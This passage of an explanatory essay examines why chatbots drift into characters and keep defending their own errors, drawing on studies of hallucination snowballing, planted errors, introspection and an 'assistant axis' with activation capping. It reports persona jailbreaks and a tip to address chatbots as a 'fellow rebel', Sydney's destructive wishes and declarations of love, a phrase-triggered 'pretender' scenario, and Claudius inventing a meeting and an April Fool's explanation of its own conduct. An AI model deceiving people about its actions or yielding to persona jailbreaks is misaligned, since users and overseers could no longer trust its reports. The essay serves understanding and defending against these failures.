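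Nardo also suggested that training might leave only pretenders who behave perfectly until they encounter a particular phrase. This version is harder to answer. If the con man sounded exactly like the guide until someone mentioned the crypt, the probability that the speaker was the con man would stay at 5 per cent however many honest-sounding lines he spoke before then.

The calculation without drift covers only lines drawn from the mixture. A user's line comes from outside it, and one such line can reverse the odds. Suppose the con man is at 95 per cent and the user writes that the police have just caught an impostor who was feeding the guide his lines through an earpiece. If this line is 50 times more likely in a story with an honest guide than in one with a con man, the con man's probability falls to about 30 per cent. In the pizzeria scene, the narrator did something similar by declaring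 a sad character happy. Users can also push the other way. To get a chatbot to break its rules, Nardo recommended speaking to it as a fellow rebel.

### How real models differ

Real models depart from the formula in several ways. First, operators can set the software that draws the tokens to favour likely ones more strongly than the model's probabilities do. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials at its standard setting, and in 89.5 per cent at one of the lowest settings that Huang and colleagues tried. If the software in the cathedral example always chose the likelier kind of line, every line would sound honest, since even the con man usually sounds honest. The probability of the con man would then fall from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent after ten lines. Even if it started at 95 per cent, it would drop below 50 per cent after 14 lines. Whether a change of character lasts can therefore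 depend on this setting, which is unrelated to either character.

Under the formula, a line counts equally wherever it comes in the conversation, provided its ratio stays the same. But Huang and his co-authors thought that recent questions outweighed earlier ones in the 250-question games. Their number game is more direct evidence that models don't divide probability as the formula requires. A mixture of truthful players who have each chosen one number would not produce a sum near zero or above 2.

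Shanahan and his co-authors were mainly describing models before they are trained to play the assistant. After that training, a model's probabilities also reflect the replies the developers rewarded, which could make a return to the assistant character more likely than the mixture would suggest. Nardo feared the opposite, because a character who only pretends to be helpful would earn the same rewards as one who really is. Someone replied that a pretender who never reveals himself in training would gain no advantage over the sincere character, so equal rewards give no reason to expect training to make the problem worse.

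It is also unclear what the characters in the formula are. The two men in the cathedral could equally be one man who becomes more suspicious once he has said something suspicious. With the right probabilities, both descriptions predict the same lines. According to a summary of a planned follow-up, in the discussion below the post, the division into characters is not unique, which leaves the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". The formula can still explain why a few lines might change a chatbot's behaviour for a long time, but the weights in the cathedral example are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from a conversation.

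## Wrong answers that models go on defending

In the cathedral example, a suspicious line made further suspicious lines more likely, even though nobody had pressed the man to say it. A wrong answer to a factual question may affect later sentences in the same way. Wrong answers are easier to study than changes of character, because researchers can check each sentence against the facts and ask the model about the same facts in a new conversation.

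### "No" first, reasons afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for cases in which one false statement leads a model to make others to support it. They called this "hallucination snowballing", a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. They asked GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then in use 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 of each of three kinds. The table gives an example of each kind, with GPT-4's mistake and its reply when the researchers asked about that mistake in a new conversation.

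| Question | Correct answer | GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 10733 a prime number? | Yes | No, it is 3 × 3577 | 10733 is not divisible by 3 |
| Did a senator for New Hampshire ever attend the University of Pennsylvania? | No | Yes, John P. Hale | Hale went to Bowdoin |
| Given a list of 12 flights, can one fly from city B to city E? | No | Yes, by a route that includes a flight from K to G | There is no flight from K to G |

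The correct answer was yes for every prime number and no for every question of the other two kinds. The researchers chose these answers so that a wrong one would need a specific false claim to support it, such as a pair of factors. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. On average, ChatGPT was right 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 17 per cent, both worse than the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. But in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

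Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the first word of the answer. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, but finding factors or tracing a route takes many dependent steps, so the opening "No" is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a reason for it, and if the number is prime, any factors the model offers will be wrong. The model could still write "Actually, it is prime", and GPT-4 did correct itself this way in a few cases.

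The results don't show that the models knew the answers to the original questions. Checking whether 3 divides a number is easier than finding out whether the number is prime. The correct reply to a question about a false claim was also always no, so a model that tended to say no would have done well, and eleven of the models in the number game had that tendency. Above all, the researchers asked in a new conversation that didn't include the first answer. The study therefore supports the weakest sense of "trapped", in which earlier lines make similar lines more likely. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have noticed its mistake if the user had asked about the factor 3 straight away.

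The models did much better when the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the reasoning came before the answer. They made no mistakes about senators, and their error rates fell to 10 per cent or less for primes and 30 per cent or less for flights. But a model could still make a mistake early in its reasoning and then defend it. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had only two, then made up a third to complete the list. In about 95 per cent of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning included a false claim that supported an earlier mistake. Making the choice of tokens more random hardly helped. The researchers suggested training models on examples that give a wrong solution, apologise and then give a correct one.

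### Errors in a running total

Zhang and his co-authors had to wait for the models to make mistakes. To measure the effect of mistakes, a researcher needs to vary their number while keeping everything else the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple sum.

Each model had a list of common five-letter words with values between −99 and 99. At every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's value to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. In the main experiment, the models had to give the total without any working.

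All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But even with Qwen3 32B, the best of this group, fewer than half the runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability

pᵗ

If a model is right on 99 per cent of turns, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half after 69 turns. For that to happen in 15 turns, as it did with Qwen3 32B, a model with constant accuracy would have to be right on about 95.5 per cent of turns. Qwen3 32B began close to 100 per cent, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way, and the researchers confirmed this by measuring it. They point out that people usually get better at a task with practice.

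The drop could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, varied the proportion of wrong totals from zero upwards, and examined its answer at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had added the new value correctly to the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against it.

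Even when every earlier total was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more mistakes in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts) were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the planted mistakes increased. Greater size had therefore solved most of the problem with length, but not the problem with mistakes, which is a form of self-conditioning.

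This differs from GPT-4's defence of a wrong factor, because no model had to defend an earlier total and adding the next value correctly would not have contradicted anything. The models became less careful in general, which Sinha and his co-authors describe as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". If the model is seen as a mixture of characters, each wrong total shifts weight from a careful bookkeeper to a careless one, though the experiment measured only the additions.

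When the researchers hid a model's old mistakes by showing it only its most recent turns, the model kept going for longer. This suits a running total, where only the last figure matters, but it would ruin a story that depended on something from twenty turns earlier.

Reasoning models did better still. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after only wrong answers as after only right ones. Sinha and his co-authors suggest two explanations. The models' training rewarded correct results, which may have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in the context. The software also removed their reasoning notes after each turn, so they worked on each new word more or less afresh. The researchers read the notes and found no references to earlier answers.

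Asking the ordinary Gemma 3 models to write out their working did not stop them from becoming less accurate as the mistakes increased, even with suitable working written into the history. The researchers also told models to check the previous total before adding to it. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of room. Checking made little difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. The Qwen3 models' protection seems to come from either their training or the removal of old notes, but the experiment doesn't show which.

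Ignoring one's earlier answers works well in arithmetic, where an earlier mistake is no reason to make another, but it may not carry over to role-play. If a model playing a patient ignored its earlier lines, it would lose details they had established, such as the patient's wooden leg.

The sum is also much simpler than the work people give to chatbots. To estimate roughly how often the effect occurs elsewhere, the researchers read annotated failures from three tests in which models carry out tasks such as online shopping. They judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, as when a model kept rewording the same fruitless search. These figures depend on the researchers' interpretation of other people's notes and exclude runs in which a model made a mistake and recovered.

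### From one false claim to the next

In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looks for the same effect in ordinary factual prose. Four Qwen3 models of different sizes wrote long answers to open questions. Claude, with web search, split the answers into claims and labelled each supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the claims that followed an unsupported claim with those that followed a supported one.

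False claims can cluster without causing one another, because a model that knows little about a subject will get many things wrong. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti kept only answers that contained claims of both kinds. The table's last column gives the difference between the two percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
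|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

For the largest of these models, an unsupported claim raised the chance that the next would be unsupported from 29 to 50 per cent. That is a strong effect, but half of the next claims were still supported. If each claim depended only on the one before it, the chance of five more unsupported claims in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A run of unsupported claims would last for two claims on average, compared with 1.4 without the effect.

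Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". The ratio rises with size mainly because bigger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one. The difference in percentage points hardly changes from the second model onwards. The smallest model could not have reached a ratio of 1.71, since 1.71 times 74 per cent is more than 100 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model is more reliable after an unsupported claim than the smallest is after a supported one, so a user worried about false statements would still do better with the bigger model.

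The ratios don't establish that one false claim causes the next. When Chakrabarti included all the answers, the ratio for the 8-billion model was 2.85, so the ratio depends heavily on which answers are counted. Keeping only answers that mix true and false claims can't remove every difference in difficulty, because an answer may begin with a writer's famous novels and end with her cousins' names. It also discards answers that were false from beginning to end, where earlier false claims may have influenced later ones most.

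Chakrabarti therefore tried to change what a model wrote after going wrong. A larger model from the same family read along and gave its own probability for each possible next token. For a token x, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x according to the smaller model) − log p(x according to the larger model)

If the smaller model assigns a token twice the probability that the larger one does, δ is about 0.69, and if it assigns half the probability, δ is about −0.69. The average of δ over the tokens the smaller model might choose measures how far apart the two models are overall. The spread of δ, which Chakrabarti calls "risk", measures how much the difference between the models varies from token to token.

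The intervention began wherever the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated. For two tokens, it narrowed the spread of the smaller model's probabilities without changing their average. Keeping the average fixed was meant to prevent the smaller model from simply moving closer to the larger one. The smaller model then continued by itself until the procedure found another such place.

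In six models from three families, this reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent. The share fell from 46 to 12 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 61 to 39 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. When Chakrabarti widened the spread instead, the Qwen3 and OLMo models made at least as many unsupported claims as before. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have improved the answers.

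The size of the reduction is much less certain. Chakrabarti tried several settings and, after seeing the results, reported the best one for each model. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests began from only about 20 answers per model. The method also needs a better-informed model, so Chakrabarti describes the result in the preprint as a ceiling, not a method ready for use. No person checked Claude's labels, and the experiments didn't cover reasoning or dialogue.

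A second version narrowed the spread only between one unsupported claim and the next. With the first false claim still in the text, 21 to 60 per cent of the next ones, depending on the model and setting, no longer came out false. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could return to the truth with its mistake still in view, because Chakrabarti had picked cases in which the next claim had been false. Simply having the model write those claims again would have made some of them sound. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the intervention prevented 33 to 39 per cent of the false claims, but according to the table, about half of such claims should be sound without any help.

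Chakrabarti also measured how uncertain the models were as they wrote. Uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, but at least half of that rise disappeared within one token. A standard test for hallucinations has a model answer several times and measures how much the answers disagree. The warning signal from this test was 28 to 34 per cent weaker for later false claims in a run than for the first. By this measure, a model shows less doubt when it builds on a mistake than when it first makes one, but low disagreement doesn't show that the model would deny the mistake if a user asked about it.

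### Whether it matters who wrote the line

Sinha and his co-authors planted the wrong totals where the models' own replies would normally appear, so the models were responding to someone else's mistakes. A model gives the same probabilities for the next token whenever the context is the same, whoever wrote it. But a planted line usually differs from what the model would have written, and the model may respond to that difference.

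Lindsey (2026) tested this with single words in experiments at Anthropic in 2025, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

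The models could have called "bread" an accident just because it had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether anything else was involved, Lindsey added a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity as it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the planted word an accident less often. In the published example, it said it had meant "bread" and made up a reason, then backed away from the reason because it was so odd. Adding the pattern for some other word had no comparable effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the planted reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the reply, not just on how the reply looked.

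Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable in current models. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the others, and a random word in a short exchange is much easier to notice than a wrong total among ninety-nine others. The experiment also suggests why a model might not disown its own mistake. When GPT-4 begins an answer with "No", its internal state before that word presumably favoured "No". If it used the same test as Opus 4.1, it would correctly conclude that it had meant to say "No", and that would give it no reason to take the answer back.

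A follow-up paper, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), found that models respond to the difference between their own answers and other models' even when not asked about it. G. and Lindsey had five chatbot models answer the same 20 questions, then measured how certain each was about the next token while reading all the answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own. The effect was missing in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In models of about 70 billion, reading another model's answers raised uncertainty by as much as having 10 to 50 per cent more tokens to choose from. A version of Llama that had completed only the first phase of training didn't show the effect. The effect also appeared when the researchers told all the models to talk like pirates, so it isn't confined to the assistant character.

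G. and Lindsey did not plant mistakes, and a more certain model is not necessarily wrong more often. But if a model does continue its own text more confidently, experiments with planted errors may understate how strongly a model's own errors influence what it writes next, though nobody has shown this directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted trivial preferences, such as a liking for blockbuster games over indie ones, and found that models often returned to their usual preference without reporting that the earlier words were not theirs.

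### Playing a mistake and making one

GPT-4's factors justify its mistaken "No" much as an improviser's explanation justifies a slip on stage. "3 × 3577" might have been a good line in a scene about a crooked mathematician, but the person who asked about 10733 had not agreed to take part in a story.

The actor who plays the patient with woodworm knows throughout that his leg is healthy, and can say so when someone calls "cut". Models also often have access to the correct facts after a mistake. GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims in a new conversation, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time. Neither result shows that a model keeps track of the correct fact while it writes the false claim, as the actor does. Uncertainty rises sharply at the first false claim, which may be a sign of something similar, but the rise fades almost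 at once, while the actor's knowledge lasts the whole scene.

A better comparison with calling "cut" would be to question the model in the same conversation, with the false statements still in place. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with six-turn conversations about photographs, although the error came from the model's conversation partner, who gave a false description of the picture at the third turn. Accuracy collapsed over the next few turns, then recovered considerably at the sixth, when the partner asked the model to look closely at the image again. The false description was still in the conversation, so the models did not need a new one to answer correctly. But they had an image to go back to, and GPT-4 had nothing like that for its prime numbers. The test also doesn't show how often the models would have looked again without being told.

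## Sydney and Claudius: two assistants that took on another character

Chatbots can make false claims about themselves as well as about other subjects. In February 2023, Microsoft's search assistant told a journalist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. About two years later, Claudius, an automated shopkeeper at Anthropic, promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had asked for either role. The journalist had to close the conversation to get away from Sydney, whereas Claudius invented an explanation and went back to work.

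### Roose's offers and Sydney's

According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had early access to the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. He had seen screenshots of the chatbot's odd replies and wanted to test its limits. He told Thompson (2023) that he began the conversation on the night of Valentine's Day, and that it lasted about two hours and ran to 10,000 words.

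Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, reports that the chatbot at first said it was not stressed, but that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". Roose asked which abilities it wished it had, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds the desires they hide from the world, and asked about the chatbot's own. The chatbot asked him not to judge it, then wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It listed destructive things it would do if it gave in to its shadow, such as hacking websites, and accused Roose of manipulating it with his questions.

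Later the chatbot told Roose a secret, that its name was Sydney (the developers' code name for the project) and that it wanted to be with him. It said it loved him because he was the first person to listen to it. By Roose's account, declarations of love filled roughly the last third of the conversation.

| What entered the conversation | Who introduced it | What the other did with it |
|---|---|---|
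| Abilities the chatbot wished it had | Roose | The chatbot answered, and they discussed its limits |
| The shadow self | Roose | The chatbot wrote of wanting to be free and listed destructive acts |
| The name Sydney and the secret love | The chatbot | Roose said he was happily married |
| The happy marriage | Roose | The chatbot denied that he was happy |
| Shopping for a rake | Roose | The chatbot gave advice, then returned to love |

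Roose therefore supplied the premise for the dark wishes, and the chatbot accepted it by confessing to them. Replying that it had no shadow self would have rejected the premise, as "what yacht club?" would in an improvised scene. The declaration of love was the chatbot's own offer, but it followed easily from what came before, because the two had been discussing hidden desires and Roose was the only other character available.

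When Roose said he was happily married, the chatbot answered, "You're married, but you're not happy." In a farce, this would be quite a skilful line, because it keeps the marriage and makes it an obstacle. But it also denies what Roose had just said about his real marriage. The actor who didn't want to be Vakhtangov's dental patient had the same problem, because his partner treated his refusal as a symptom.

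Roose then tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then wrote, "I just want to love you." Pringle says that attempts to change the conversation failed, which is fair overall, but the rake advice shows that the chatbot could still answer as an assistant for at least one reply.

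In *You've never talked to a language model*, Schmidt (2023) writes that once the chatbot proclaims its love it "has to commit to the infatuation". The reply above also counts against taking this to mean that it had to do so in every line. Its earlier declarations probably made further ones more likely, which is the weakest sense of "trapped". Roose eventually gave up and closed the chat.

The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reports that when a Washington Post reporter called the chatbot Sydney, it became defensive and abruptly ended the conversation. It never did this to Roose, perhaps because a character who has fallen in love is less likely to leave than one who has taken offence.

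### Microsoft's broom

The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published an explanation of the chatbot's behaviour. GeekWire reports that, according to the company, in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft also said that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied users' tone.

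Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, attributed more of the behavior to the user. Mollman (2023) reports him saying that the further someone tries to "tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further the chatbot gets from reality. Roose had admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. Scott's explanation accounts well for the chatbot's talk of a shadow self but less well for its declarations of love, because a chatbot that merely copied Roose's tone should have become less affectionate when he turned it down.

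Within days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that users had to clear the context after each session, by clicking a broom icon, so that the model wouldn't get confused. This ended the conversation much as a sweep edit ends an improvised scene. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns per conversation and said it intended to go higher.

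The limit works regardless of what the model was about to write, because clearing the context removes any declaration of love that the next line would have to be consistent with. But it doesn't teach the model how to leave a role, and it clears harmless conversations too. Microsoft also gave the chatbot something closer to an exit line. WHYY found that it now answered many questions by apologizing and saying it preferred not to continue the conversation.

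Ending conversations early can't help if the assistant takes on the character in its first reply. In February 2024, a Reddit user found that one leading question could make the same product, by then called Copilot, answer as a tyrant who demanded worship and threatened anyone who objected. According to Understanding AI, Microsoft fixed this within days.

How often such things happened in 2023 is uncertain. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that they were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. Testers had more reason to publish a strange conversation than a dull one, but no particular reason to report every strange one to Microsoft. Roose was not the only reporter to have a strange conversation. The chatbot had already complained to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press about its press coverage, insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler.

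### A shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in the company's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, searched for suppliers, set prices and used Slack to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. It kept notes because the full history of the business would not fit in its context. People from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop. Claudius's instructions described it as "a digital agent", but also gave it a name, an email address and a home office.

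On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, in person to sign its contract with the company. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blazer and tie.

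Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. At some point it noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security where it had supposedly learned that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius told the baffled employees that the joke explained its behavior, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

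Roose had asked Sydney about a shadow self, but as far as Anthropic reports, nobody had asked Claudius anything that would prompt it to mention Sarah or a blazer. Each of its claims still supported an earlier one, much as GPT-4's invented factors supported its "No". The contract implied a signing, and someone who attended the signing in person could presumably also deliver snacks. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions had described email.

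### Leaving one false story through another

The April Fool's explanation is a good example of justifying. By the morning of 1 April, the record contained statements that Claudius was a digital agent and that it had visited Evergreen Terrace, which could not both be true in any ordinary way. Claudius could have written that the claim about the visit was a mistake, but it invented a cause that fitted both statements. It said that someone had modified it to believe it was human, and an AI modified in that way might well talk about its blazer. The patient with the wooden leg did something similar when he moved his amputation into the past.

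Unlike the patient's line, however, which gave the scene more to play, Claudius's explanation gave it a way to stop. Claudius left the role in the sense that it returned to the assistant character, again described itself correctly as an AI, and resumed its job. It did not leave if leaving also requires a true account of what has just happened, because it replaced the story about the blazer with one about a prank. Its return to the assistant character was therefore not a good reason to rely on its explanation.

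In a real business, the second story could do more harm than the first because people would be far more likely to believe it. Hardly anyone would expect a language model to turn up in a red tie, but a security team might spend days looking for whoever had supposedly tampered with Claudius. Claudius had also written the meeting into its notes, which could have misled it later.

Claudius may have needed April Fool's Day to get out of the role, or the date may just have been a convenient explanation. Anthropic says it isn't clear how Claudius recovered, and nobody repeated the episode on another date to see whether it would recover then. Employees had objected before Claudius came up with the explanation, and their objections may have prompted it to look for one.

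Claudius also slipped out of its assigned role, but it kept returning to the assistant character. Its instructions made it the owner of a business that had to earn a profit, but customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too eager to please.

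### Finding the assistant in a model's activity

Neither episode shows what was happening inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and her co-authors examined the internal workings of three other models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers differ systematically when a model plays a character.

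They began with 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and demon. For each role, they wrote five sets of instructions and asked the same 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies. They did the same with the model answering as itself. A second model threw out replies that didn't really express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the remaining replies for each role, and subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant:

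v = (average for the assistant) − (average for the roles)

The result is a direction, v, called the assistant axis. A new reply's position on this axis is the product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activations. The product is larger the more the reply resembles the default assistant.

Any two averages differ, so such a direction might have meant little. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, without specifying which end should be the assistant's. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. It pointed much the same way as v. This suggests that these models represent characters as differing mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

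The researchers also tested what happens when they push a model's activations away from the assistant. Without the push, Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger and said it was Qwen, a language model. With the push, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Playing an economist in the same condition, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. These inventions resemble Claudius's claim to have visited Evergreen Terrace, although nobody measured Claudius's activations. Harder pushes often produced a mystical or theatrical voice.

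The direction seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and her colleagues applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had completed only the first phase of training. When pushed towards the assistant end, these versions described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Later training apparently started with a character based on helpful people and added the knowledge that it is an AI.

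### Which conversations move a model

To see how far models move from the assistant character on their own, the researchers had a second model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about AI. The pattern was the same with each of the three models that played the user.

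Routine messages, such as technical questions and requests for a checklist or edits to a text, brought the assistant back or kept the model near its default. Users moved it away by confiding in it, asking for writing in a particular voice, demanding to know what its experience was like, or accusing it of hiding behind its training. Roose's question about a shadow self was of this second kind, while his question about a rake was a routine request.

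Something similar seems to have happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter described in Understanding AI. He had used ChatGPT for years for recipes and other everyday matters. In May 2025, a question about pi turned into a philosophical discussion, and the chatbot called his remarks incredibly insightful. The exchange went on for weeks.

Lu and her colleagues then tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. That message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on the model's previous position. If so, earlier lines influence the model less than Schmidt supposed. But a long conversation about loneliness contains many messages about loneliness, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones.

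One of their own examples suggests that earlier turns in the conversation do matter. When they told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, its position dropped far from the assistant's. Questions about the broker's background kept it there, while practical questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research, raised it. After enough practical questions, its position reached the assistant's usual range. Qwen had consistently answered harmful requests until then, but it refused the next one, for help with a false passport, in half of the repetitions.

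Some invented figures show why the word "enough" matters. Suppose 0 is the broker and 100 is the assistant. If only the latest message counted, one practical question would move the model from 0 to 100. If each practical question instead moved it half the remaining distance, it would reach 50, then 75, then 87.5. Qwen's gradual return looks more like the second case. If Bing's chatbot behaved the same way, a single reply about rakes would have left it halfway between Sydney and the assistant.

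Other findings suggest that the assistant character is harder to dislodge. In the *ANIMASK* stories, models that were playing characters mostly made the choices they would have made anyway. Both results can be right, because this one concerns decisions in a story and the other concerns activations in a conversation. A model playing a ghost may talk like one while still making the choices it would make as an assistant.

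Models can also drift in the opposite direction. Lu and her co-authors cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues, in which models lost the persona set by their instructions within a few turns. Li and colleagues thought this happened because attention to those instructions faded as the conversation grew. That can't explain the drift in therapy conversations, because the models in them were given no instructions and hardly drifted in coding conversations of similar length.

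All of these users were simulated. The three models were not the most capable of their time, and none reasoned in writing before replying (Qwen can, but the researchers switched this off). A model that does so might notice that it is taking on the character of Alex Carter, or it might use the reasoning to invent more details of Carter's life.

### Limiting the movement

Since the researchers could measure a model's position, they could also stop it from falling too low. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at some of the model's layers as follows:

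h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position allowed, and v has a length of 1. Suppose τ is 10. If a reply's position is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing. If its position is 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3 times v and brings the position up to 10. The researchers set τ at roughly the position of an average assistant reply.

They tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 requests that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. Such requests had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the three models, compared with less than 5 per cent for the same questions without a persona. Capping reduced the harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and instruction-following. The researchers had tried many combinations of layers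 and limits and reported the best, so the reduction might be smaller on other requests.

They also replayed some of the worst conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one of the originals, a simulated user became attached to Llama, which claimed it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". This is close to what Sydney told Roose. The user later spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama approved. In the replay, Llama suggested that the user also turn to other people and recognised their suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

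With capping, Qwen still played the information broker, but the character now steered requests towards legal alternatives or refused them. We would want the same from a human improviser, who can play a crook without helping anyone in the audience commit fraud.

A character can also be far from the assistant without being dangerous. Angels and demons lay about equally far from it, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. Position on the axis predicted harmful answers only moderately well, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A limit on distance therefore restrains angels as much as demons, which may hinder people who are writing plays.

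### Asking a model to break character

Toner claimed in TIME that a chatbot asked to break character will only take on another one. She also thought it futile to look for its true self with probing questions. The measurements support her second point, since pressing a model to drop its act and say what it really experiences was one of the most reliable ways to move it away from the assistant character. Someone who does this may believe they are ending the scene, but the request works as an offer to start a new one about a machine that confesses.

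Her broader claim is weaker. The assistant is itself a character, and evidence from the half-trained models suggests that it is partly made from human ones. But ordinary questions moved Qwen from the broker back towards the particular character its developers had trained, without anyone asking it to stop playing the role. A model that leaves a role does not simply adopt whichever persona is available.

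The narrower claim was that a model can't return to the assistant character and correctly describe both what it is and what it has been doing. Qwen did part of this when it gave its real name while playing a debugger. This was a modest achievement, because the researchers had chosen debuggers and similar roles as ones that models usually play without forgetting they are AIs. Claudius had moved much further from its default character. When it returned, it correctly described what it was but gave an inaccurate account of the previous day.
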